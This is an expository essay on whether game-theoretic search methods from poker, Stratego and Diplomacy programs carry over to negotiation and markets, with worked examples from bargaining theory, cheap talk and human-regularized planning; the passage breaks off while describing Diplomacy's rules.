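# Does game-theoretic search carry over from games to negotiation and markets?

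## Search in games and what it would mean for it to transfer

Game-theoretic search is a way for a computer program to make decisions when the result also depends on what others do. During play, the program works out its next move by looking ahead through the moves it could make and the replies others could give. Such programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and have reached human level at Diplomacy, a seven-player board game built around alliances. Negotiation and trade look similar on paper, since several parties with private information make moves and counter-moves and receive payoffs at the end.

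Researchers have long seen the resemblance between games and settings such as negotiation and markets, but they have not always agreed about what follows from it. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) lists negotiation and strategic pricing among the settings where hidden information matters, and calls its poker techniques largely domain independent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), also co-written by Noam Brown, says that the theoretical grounding of the earlier breakthroughs does not hold in mixtures of cooperation and competition such as business negotiations. Both statements can be true, because a technique can run, and even win, where the theory behind it no longer applies.

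### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation that can be described by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation in which a player might have to act. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a strategy, and so is "each gesture a third of the time".

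Chess is a game of perfect information, since both players see the whole board. Poker and the sale of a used car are games of imperfect information, because each poker player holds private cards and the car's buyer does not know how low the seller would go. Hidden information changes what counts as a good move. A strong chess move stays strong however often a player makes it, but the value of betting with a good poker hand depends on how often the player also bets with a bad one. If she bets only with her best hands, everyone will fold when she bets.

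In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss, as when two players compete for a pot. In a general-sum game, players can gain or lose together. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives a standard example in which Monica wants to see a film and Gary wants to watch football, but each would rather go along with the other than go alone. If both choose the film, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1. If both choose football, Monica gets 1 and Gary gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

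A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others. Always playing paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but it loses to someone who always plays scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each gesture a third of the time. Monica and Gary's game has three: both go to the film, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they miss each other five times in nine and get an average payoff of 2/3 each, which is worse for both of them than either joint outing.

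Equilibrium strategies are especially attractive in two-player zero-sum games because a player who follows one will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the game is fair or the players take turns in each seat. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this worst-case thinking with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn against any reply. The other wins a rook against nearly every reply, but one reply takes the queen. Planning for the worst case means taking the pawn, which is sensible against an opponent who wants the queen but less obviously so for Monica, who is not facing an enemy.

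Programs usually find such strategies through self-play, playing against copies of themselves and shifting towards whatever earns more. Self-play is training done before the match, while search happens during it. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known systems combine them, but some systems do very well on training alone. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network by plain self-play for an online strategy game with hidden information, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Because the network played without search, these wins are not evidence that search works. A game solver is any algorithm that computes an equilibrium or a best response from a formal description of a game. It can run months in advance or in the seconds before a move, and only the second counts as search.

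### One update of regret matching

Behind most strong poker programs lies a simple rule called regret matching. Neller and Lanctot explain it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player shows rock, the opponent shows paper, and the player's payoff is −1. Against paper, showing paper would have drawn (0) and scissors would have won (+1). The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player's actual choice earned:

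- rock: −1 − (−1) = 0
- paper: 0 − (−1) = 1
- scissors: 1 − (−1) = 2

The rule then makes each action's next probability proportional to its accumulated regret, counting only positive regrets. Writing R(a) for the accumulated regret of action a,

p(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ_b max(0, R(b)),

with equal probabilities if no regret is positive. The regrets here sum to 3, so in the next round the player shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

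Suppose the draw is scissors and the opponent plays rock. The new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding them to the old regrets gives 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

This rule would work poorly against a person. As Neller and Lanctot point out, an opponent who understood it could do the same calculation, see that the player favours scissors, and play rock. The rule is useful inside a computer, where both sides apply it against each other for many rounds. Each side's strategy keeps changing from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

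Poker needs an extension of this method, because a hand involves several decisions in a row and the players cannot see each other's cards. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a separate regret table for every information state, which *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) defines as the set of histories that a player cannot tell apart. For example, holding two queens when the other player has just raised is one information state, whatever cards the other player has. After each simulated hand, the program revisits the decisions, computes what the alternatives would have earned given how everyone currently plays, and updates the tables.

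### How a poker program searches

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10^161 decision points. No computer could visit them all, so poker programs do some of their computation before the game and the rest during play. Pluribus, the six-player program that Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, is a good example.

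Before play begins, the program computes a baseline strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. It first shrinks the game by grouping bets of nearly the same size and hands that play alike, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight. It then runs a form of CFR in self-play on the smaller game, starting from random play and using no human data. For Pluribus, this took eight days on a single server and cost about $144 in rented computing. Other programs get their baseline differently. For example, the Diplomacy agent of Gray and colleagues starts from a neural network that imitates human play.

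During a match, Pluribus follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round. After that, it looks ahead from the current position by building a more detailed tree of the bets and cards that could come next. Its opponents will respond to the whole range of hands it might have, so it has to plan for all of them. It tracks the probability that its own strategy would have led to this point with each possible hand, works out a strategy for all the hands together, and then plays the action that strategy gives for its actual cards.

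The look-ahead has to stop somewhere, and the program then needs an estimate of what the position is worth. A chess program can attach one number to each position. With hidden information, a single number can be badly wrong, as the same paper shows with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first but keeps the gesture hidden. If the first player's program looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will then play each gesture a third of the time, it values all three options at exactly zero and has no reason not to play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper, and rock would then be worth −1.

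Pluribus avoids this problem by letting each player choose, at the points where the search stops, among four ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan then loses to one of these continuations during the search, before any money is at stake. Repeated regret updates over this small tree shift probability towards better actions, much as in the rock-paper-scissors example, until the program acts. Searching a single position took between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

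Libratus, an earlier two-player program, played Baby Tartanian8, the leading poker program of 2016, both with and without search. Using only its raw blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand, with a margin of error of 15, which amounts to a tie. With search during play, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. This kind of comparison, with the same baseline and with search switched on and off, is the right kind of evidence for a claim about search, in negotiation as well as in poker.

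### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, Libratus played four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. A $200,000 prize pool gave them a reason to keep trying. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the lead as $1,766,250 in chips. At night, the program worked out responses to bet sizes its opponents had used that were missing from its blueprint. It mostly did not try to exploit their mistakes, because doing so would have made its own play easier to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Brown recalling that Libratus's very large bets, which looked odd at the time, became much more popular in high-stakes poker afterwards.

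Pluribus followed in 2019. Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns filling five seats against one copy of the program. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 25), after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. This is a very high rate by professional standards, though the evidence is weaker than for Libratus (p = 0.028). In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and the program won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

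Search has since advanced to games with far more hidden information. The poker methods needed more computation as hidden information grew, and Texas hold'em has little of it, with 1,326 possible private hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces out of the other's sight, has over 10^33 possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that draws likely arrangements from a trained model, plays candidate moves forward against them, and makes one more learning update for the current move only. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. The same design set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

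The amount of hidden information is therefore no longer the main obstacle to using search in new settings. Sokota and colleagues say the approach suits problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. The rules of Stratego effectively provide one, but in a negotiation someone must first model how a person decides whether to accept an offer.

Pluribus plays six-player poker, but it is weaker evidence about dealings among several parties than the number of players suggests. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that poker players often fold early until only two remain, and that the rules strictly prohibit collusion. The players therefore cannot make deals, and they communicate only through the size and timing of their bets. The total number of chips is also fixed, so good play cannot make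 the six players richer as a group. In Diplomacy, by contrast, two-player situations are rare and a player cannot make progress without allies.

### Surplus, reservation prices and trust

Suppose two people are bargaining over a used bicycle. The seller will accept no less than $300, and the buyer will pay no more than $400. These limits are called their reservation prices. If they fail to agree, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money, an outcome called the disagreement point. A sale creates a surplus of $100, which is their total gain over having no deal. The price determines how they split it. At $360, the seller gains $60 and the buyer gains $40.

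One well-known proposal for a reasonable price, also from John Nash, is the price that maximises the product of the two gains. At $360 the product is 60 × 40 = 2,400. At $350 it peaks at 50 × 50 = 2,500. Economists call this quantity the Nash product and the outcome that maximises it the Nash bargaining solution, which is different from a Nash equilibrium.

The bicycle sale resembles poker in some ways. Neither side knows the other's reservation price, just as poker players don't know each other's cards, and between $300 and $400 every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. But when a poker player folds, someone else collects the pot, whereas if the buyer walks away at $360, neither side gets any of the $100 surplus. Never conceding may therefore look safe by poker standards and still prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. If the two are also negotiating other terms,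 such as delivery or a spare set of tyres, they can increase the surplus by each conceding what matters less to them.

Trust here means acting on a statement or expectation that the other side could profit by betraying. A buyer who sends $350 before the bicycle arrives is trusting the seller, who would gain by keeping both the money and the bicycle. She would need much less trust if she inspected the bicycle and paid on the spot. A buyer can also trust words alone, as when she raises her bid because the seller mentions another offer of $380. The seller's statement is cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs.

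Poker involves a lot of deception but almost no trust in this sense. A bet is not a promise, and a player who believed what an opponent said about his cards would lose money. So the record of the poker programs is little evidence of whether an agent can tell which promises to rely on, or whether people would be wise to rely on its promises.

### Four meanings of transfer

Someone who reports that search "works" in negotiation could mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

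The least demanding sense of transfer is that the algorithm runs in the new setting. If somebody writes the negotiation down as a game, with the possible offers, a payoff for each outcome and who knows what, the solver returns a strategy, even if the payoffs are wrong. Poker's rules specify all of this, but in a negotiation somebody has to estimate how much a customer dislikes haggling, or what a supplier would accept.

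A second claim is that the algorithm's mathematical guarantee, such as not losing on average, still holds in the new setting. Only a proof can establish this, however often the algorithm wins. An algorithm can still perform well without a guarantee, but only experiments can show that it does. Pluribus had no guarantee, since the known theorems do not cover six players, yet it beat the professionals. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) reports a similar result on a small scale. In a three-player poker game with a four-card deck, an agent playing an exact equilibrium strategy with no worst-case guarantee earned more than any of ten agents built for a class project.

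Most buyers of such a system would care whether the agent does well for its principal, the person or firm it acts for, when it negotiates with a human. Only trials with people can show this. The trials have to count failed deals as well as the prices in completed ones. They also have to separate the effect of search from that of the rest of the system, which is easy to neglect. Many current negotiating systems are language-model agents, whose messages and decisions come from a large language model. Such an agent can negotiate a good deal through the language model alone, without ever computing a tree of offers and replies.

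The last question is whether the people the agent deals with also do acceptably. Poker researchers never had to consider this, because they measured success by the professionals' losses. Negotiation has no agreed standard for an acceptable outcome. A low standard would be that counterparts end up better off than at their disagreement point and did not agree because of a falsehood. A higher one would be that they keep about as much of the surplus as they would have kept against a human negotiator. An agent could serve its principal very well in a single sale and meet neither standard. If the bicycle buyer later learns that nobody ever offered $380, she is unlikely to come back, and over enough sales the principal's results would suffer too.

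## What the theory guarantees and where the guarantees stop

The main guarantee behind the poker programs is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games. In a coin game that illustrates the theorem, Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Bob pays Ann $3 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If they choose differently, Ann pays Bob $1.

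Suppose Ann picks heads a third of the time. If Bob picks heads, she averages 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a dollar. If he picks tails, she averages −1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1, also 1/3. She therefore averages about 33 cents a round whatever Bob does, even if he knows her probabilities. Bob can hold her to that average by also picking heads a third of the time.

Von Neumann showed that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number like these 33 cents. Let A be the table of payoffs to player 1, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions. Then

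max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the most that player 1 can secure if player 2 chooses the reply that is worst for her. The middle expression is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold her. Both equal v, the value of the game. Player 1's strategy in any Nash equilibrium earns at least v against every possible reply (Etessami, 2016, lecture notes).

In an equilibrium, Bob's strategy is a best response to Ann's. Because his gains are her losses, his best response is also the reply that hurts her most, so any other reply leaves her with at least as much. This holds even if Bob is irrational, which is why a poker program can use an equilibrium strategy against a stranger. But that strategy can earn less than one that exploits the opponent's mistakes. If Bob always picked heads, Ann could make $3 a round by doing the same, but her equilibrium strategy would still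 earn her only 33 cents.

Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. As Shah explains in his course notes, they are exactly the pairs of strategies in which each player's worst-case payoff is as high as possible. Each player can therefore find an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other is aiming for. If two programs train separately and arrive at different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they play each other.

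### Dividing ten coins

Both properties fail in the Nash demand game, a simple bargaining game. Two people have ten coins to divide, and each privately writes down a demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Demands of (5,5) are an equilibrium because a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. The same is true of (7,3) and (3,7). But if the players follow different equilibria, one may demand 7 while the other demands 5, and both get nothing. Or each may demand 3, in which case they reach a deal but leave four coins unclaimed.

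Worst-case reasoning doesn't help either. If the other side demands all ten coins, a player gets nothing whatever they demand, so the most they can guarantee themselves is zero. Even both players demanding all ten coins is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

Suppose an agent trains against a copy of itself until one demands 7 and the other demands 3. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, so the training has succeeded by the usual test. The first agent then meets a person who considers half the natural share and demands 5, and both get nothing. Longer training or deeper search would not have prevented this, because the agent was already playing an exact equilibrium. More generally, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that where cooperation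 matters, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. They report that an earlier Diplomacy agent trained through self-play did poorly among human-like players, although it used search.

The game also has mixed equilibria. In one of them, each player demands 3 coins with probability 3/7 and 7 coins with probability 4/7. Each player then earns an average of 3 coins, whichever demand they make. The players do equally well, but an average of four of the ten coins are wasted, partly because both players demand 7 and get nothing about a third of the time.

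Economists have proposed reasons why one equilibrium might be more likely than the others. In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks break down. Whoever stands to get the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two towards an equal split. Different assumptions about bargaining strength lead to an unequal split. Such a model can suggest how people will behave, but someone still has to check whether they do.

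Finding even one equilibrium can be difficult in larger games. Daskalakis (2017) explains in *The Minimax Theorem* that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds one efficiently in two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games, the problem is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in general. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and Ganzfried and colleagues note that researchers widely conjecture that no such method exists. In the demand game, computing the equilibria is trivial, but a negotiating agent can still fail.

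### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide ten coins and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. The textbook solution works backwards from the last decision. A responder who cares only about coins prefers one coin to none, so she accepts any positive offer. The proposer foresees this, offers one coin and keeps nine.

Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. A responder who threatens to refuse anything below five coins can secure an even split in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But if she cares only about coins, she would not carry out the threat if offered one coin.

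Many real people do carry it out. The table shows what this means for a proposer, using illustrative acceptance rates.

| Coins offered | Coins kept if accepted | Acceptance rate | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 4.9 |

At these rates, the textbook offer earns the proposer less than half of what an even split does. In experiments, responders accept low offers somewhat more often. Colin Camerer's *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) surveys the experiments and finds that people reject offers below about a fifth of the total roughly half the time, and rarely reject offers of 40 to 50 per cent. If half of all responders accepted one coin, that offer would bring the proposer 4.5 coins on average, still less than an even split. An offer of four coins that 95% accepted would bring 5.7, more than either.

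So the best offer depends on how often people accept each amount. A search program with accurate acceptance rates would find the best offer immediately. If it instead modeled the responder as caring only about how many coins they get, it would offer one coin.

### Patience and the fair bargain

Most negotiations allow counter-offers. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and every round of delay multiplies its value to both of them by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that whoever is proposing can expect a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx to her now. The current proposer therefore has to offer her δx and keeps 1 − δx. Since this must equal x,

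x = 1/(1 + δ).

If each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth (δ = 0.9), the first proposer gets about 53% and the responder 47%. If each round halves it, the first proposer gets two thirds. When the two differ in patience, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the proposer's and responder's discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient player gets 71% by going first.

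This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so the model solves the problem of choosing among equilibria, but only under narrow conditions. Both players must know each other's patience and do nothing but bargain. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players also interact while they disagree, as when a union bargaining with a firm decides whether to strike or keep working between offers. Several equilibria can then exist, including some with costly delay.

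Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took a different approach. He left out the sequence of offers and asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet:

- No other available agreement is better for both sides.
- The agreement does not depend on the units in which either side's satisfaction is measured.
- If the two sides' possible gains are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If some of the options that the parties did not choose disappear, their choice stays the same.

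Maximizing the Nash product, as in the bicycle example, is the only rule that meets all four conditions. We can choose units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would give a larger product. We can therefore add imaginary options until the set is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. The first and third conditions require the rule to choose (1,1) from this larger set, and by the fourth, it must still choose (1,1) when the imaginary options are removed.

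Nash illustrates the rule with Bill and Jack, who barter nine objects without money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill added his box, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 8 and 6 and the product only 48. Each gain is measured in its owner's private units, so Bill's 12 and Jack's 5 do not show that Bill did better.

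The two approaches agree when the players lose almost nothing by waiting. Both shares in Rubinstein's model then approach one half, which is also the Nash solution for dividing money that both players value equally. Later researchers have used the Nash product as a target in training bargaining agents. To compute it, however, an agent needs to know what each outcome is worth to both sides. Nash assumed highly rational bargainers of equal skill who fully knew each other's preferences, but real negotiators often work hard to hide theirs.

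### When neither side knows the other's limit

When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, it can be impossible to guarantee that they complete every worthwhile deal. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers the sale of a single object, where the two valuations are independent and each could lie anywhere in a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or one side has to take part at an expected loss.

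The proof covers every possible bargaining procedure by using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their true valuations and then play their equilibrium strategies for them, with the same result. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because they could then also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which neither party gains by lying.

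However, giving both sides a reason to be honest is expensive. A seller who would accept a low price can pretend to need a high one, so he must earn something extra for admitting the truth. The same applies to a buyer who would pay a lot. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the impossibility arises because the gains from trade are too small to cover what both sides must receive.

Suppose the seller in the bicycle sale will accept no less than $300 and the buyer will pay no more than $400, but each knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $600. Both write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, the seller asks for about $358 and the buyer bids about $342, so they don't trade and the $100 surplus is lost.

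In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, here $125, so about 44% of mutually beneficial sales fail. Those sales have the least to gain, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any other voluntary procedure produces a higher average surplus in this case.

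The size of the loss depends on what the parties know. According to *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007), the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. If the seller's minimum price is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's maximum is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale, so nothing is lost. But the problem is common in practice. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the analysis to trade in several assets at once, and its motivating examples include patent portfolios and labour contracts.

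For negotiating agents, this means that a missed deal is not always a mistake. An agent that holds out for a good price will lose some sales that would have benefited both sides, and even the best possible agent will lose some if its counterpart is equally strategic. However, Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) cites an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk while bargaining achieved more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum. Farrell and Rabin interpret this as some people telling the truth even when lying would benefit them.

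### Talk and reputation

Cheap talk can carry information even between purely self-interested players if their interests overlap. In Farrell and Rabin's main example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has to assign her to a demanding or an undemanding job. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

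Many cases lie in between. Suppose a mechanic knows how much it makes sense to spend on a car, anywhere from $0 to $1,000 with equal probability, and would like the owner to spend $100 more than that. If the owner took exact figures at face value, the mechanic would inflate them. But the mechanic can credibly say whether the right amount is below or above $300. The owner then spends $150 or $650, the midpoint of each range. If the right amount is exactly $300, the mechanic would like the owner to spend $400, which is equally far from both, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the mechanic wanted the owner to overspend by $250 or more, the mechanic could not credibly convey any useful information. This example follows a standard model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, set out in Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

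Wolitzky notes that when players in a zero-sum game can talk, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. A poker program that is only trying to play an equilibrium therefore loses nothing by ignoring what opponents say about their cards. But a negotiating agent that ignored what the other side said could miss a sincere proposal that would help both sides.

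Babbling is always an equilibrium in general-sum games too, so a solver might settle on it even where honest talk would be better for the players. The payoffs also don't determine what words mean. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood the code. So there is no particular reason to expect an agent that develops its language only in self-play to end up with English.

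A further difficulty is that a speaker may want a promise to be believed without wanting to keep it. Farrell and Rabin test a promise by asking whether the speaker would want to keep it if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend one hopes to meet there, passes both tests. A promise to work hard on a joint project may fail both. Suppose each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but if only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so each would like to be believed and then slack.

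Repetition can change this. Suppose the partners work together indefinitely, each values the next round at δ times the current one, and both stop working hard for good after anyone slacks. A partner who slacks then gets 8 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 7 throughout. Working hard is at least as good as slacking when δ is at least 1/2. But slacking in every round is also an equilibrium, and many patterns in between can be equilibria if the partners are patient, so repetition gives the players even more equilibria to choose from.

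Reputation can matter even when everyone knows which round will be the last. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance of facing someone who always returns cooperation can sustain cooperation until near the end. A selfish player benefits from behaving like that person, because revealing their selfishness would end the cooperation. This requires counterparts to recognise each other and learn about past behaviour. A search that stops at the end of the current sale leaves out the business a bad reputation would lose later, unless its designers include future business in the payoffs.

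### Equilibrium play without a guarantee

Equilibrium strategies can still do well without a guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player poker against ten student programs. The game has infinitely many known equilibria, so they chose one that earlier work had recommended for its good worst case when the other players also follow equilibria from the same family. In repeated matches of 3,000 hands, their agent won about 281,000 chips overall, compared with 254,000 for the best student program. A second equilibrium from the recommended range did equally well.

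The agent followed a fixed strategy and did not search, and no people took part. The total number of chips was fixed, as in Pluribus's matches, but a fixed total alone is no safeguard once there are three players. Ganzfried and colleagues explain that adding a dummy player who receives the negative of the others' combined payoff turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game. The agent's result supports trying equilibrium strategies in games with several players, but provides little evidence about how they would fare in negotiations with people.

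Other researchers have tried to compute better equilibria for bargaining. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) studied two simulated players dividing five to seven items over up to five rounds. Each player has private valuations and a private outside offer, and can reveal whether that offer is high or low. The full game is too large to write out, so their program builds a smaller model of it. The program repeatedly solves the model, trains a best response to the solution and adds that response to the model.

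The process approached ordinary Nash equilibrium faster when each round aimed at a subgame perfect equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, at two middle settings of the model's growth rate (p = 0.007 and p = 0.006). The advantage was less consistent at other settings.

The follow-up paper *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts counterfactual regret minimization to compute perfect Bayesian equilibria, a stricter standard in which players must also hold consistent beliefs about what they cannot see and act sensibly on those beliefs. The method is proven to converge only in two-player zero-sum games, although it came close to perfect Bayesian equilibria in general-sum test games. In the bargaining game, perfect Bayesian equilibrium had no clear advantage over ordinary Nash equilibrium,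 probably because little remained hidden once the players revealed their outside offers.

Both papers use game solvers to analyse a game in advance and do not test search during play. They measure success by how little a simulated player could gain by deviating, not by how much an agent would earn when playing against a person. This difference matters in the ultimatum game, where subgame perfection rules out threats to reject low positive offers, although many people do reject them.

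### Putting human behaviour into the solver

A more direct remedy is to stop assuming that the counterpart is perfectly rational. In quantal response models, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, people are more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, but they sometimes choose worse ones. A common version makes the probability of action a proportional to exp(βu(a)), where u(a) is its expected payoff and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, choices approach best responses.

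Suppose an ultimatum responder behaves this way with β = 1 and cares only about coins. She accepts one coin 73% of the time, two coins 88% and three coins 95%. The proposer then keeps about 6.6, 7.0 and 6.7 coins on average, so two coins is the best of these offers. But whatever the value of β, a responder in this model accepts any positive offer at least half the time, so the model cannot reproduce the 20% acceptance rate in the earlier table. Reproducing that rate requires payoffs that also reflect people's dislike of unfair treatment.

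In cognitive hierarchy models, which Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong set out in 2004, people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. The simplest players choose at random, the next level best-responds to them, and each higher level best-responds to a mixture of the levels below. A solver can use either kind of model in place of a perfectly rational counterpart, but researchers have to estimate the model's parameters from people's behavior.

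Bakhtin and colleagues start from records of human play instead. Their method trains an anchor policy τ on human moves, then rewards each player for a high payoff and penalises departures from τ. After many rounds of computation, the probability of an action is approximately proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's average payoff and λ controls how closely the player stays to human habits. If τ treats all actions equally, this is the quantal response formula with β = 1/λ.

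In the ten-coin game, suppose that 80% of people demand 5, 10% demand 3 and 10% demand 7. Against them, demanding 5 earns 4.5 coins on average, demanding 3 earns 3, and demanding 7 earns 0.7. With λ = 1 and these habits as the anchor, an agent demands 5 about 97% of the time, so it avoids the deadlock the self-trained agent ran into.

Bakhtin and colleagues use this method in training and in search during play. Their agent models other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, but it plays with a low λ itself so that it can make good moves that people rarely make. They prove that the method has low regret when payoffs include the penalty for departing from the anchor. In two-player zero-sum games, this yields an approximate equilibrium of the modified game. In other games, the result does not guarantee the agent any particular payoff against people, who may behave differently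 from those whose moves trained the anchor.

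## Diplomacy tournaments against human players

A search that stays close to human habits may still play poorly against people, so researchers have had to test it in actual games. The best-known tests use Diplomacy, a game in which players need help from rivals who would also gain by betraying them.

### The rules

Seven players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe with 75 regions. Of these, 34 contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

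Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players. They can discuss anything, and their promises aren't binding. Then all seven players submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

Equal forces block each other, so a lone attacker normally fails. An Austrian army can't take Galicia from a Russian army on its own, for example, but it can if a Turkish army in a neighboring region supports the attack. The support has to match the attack exactly. If Turkey supports an attack from Vienna but Austria attacks from Budapest, the support has no effect.

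Most games end without an outright winner. Under the scoring rule researchers generally use, each player then receives a share proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. If four survivors hold 13, 9, 7 and 5 centres, they score about 52%, 25%, 15% and 8%. With seven players, the average score is always 14.3%.

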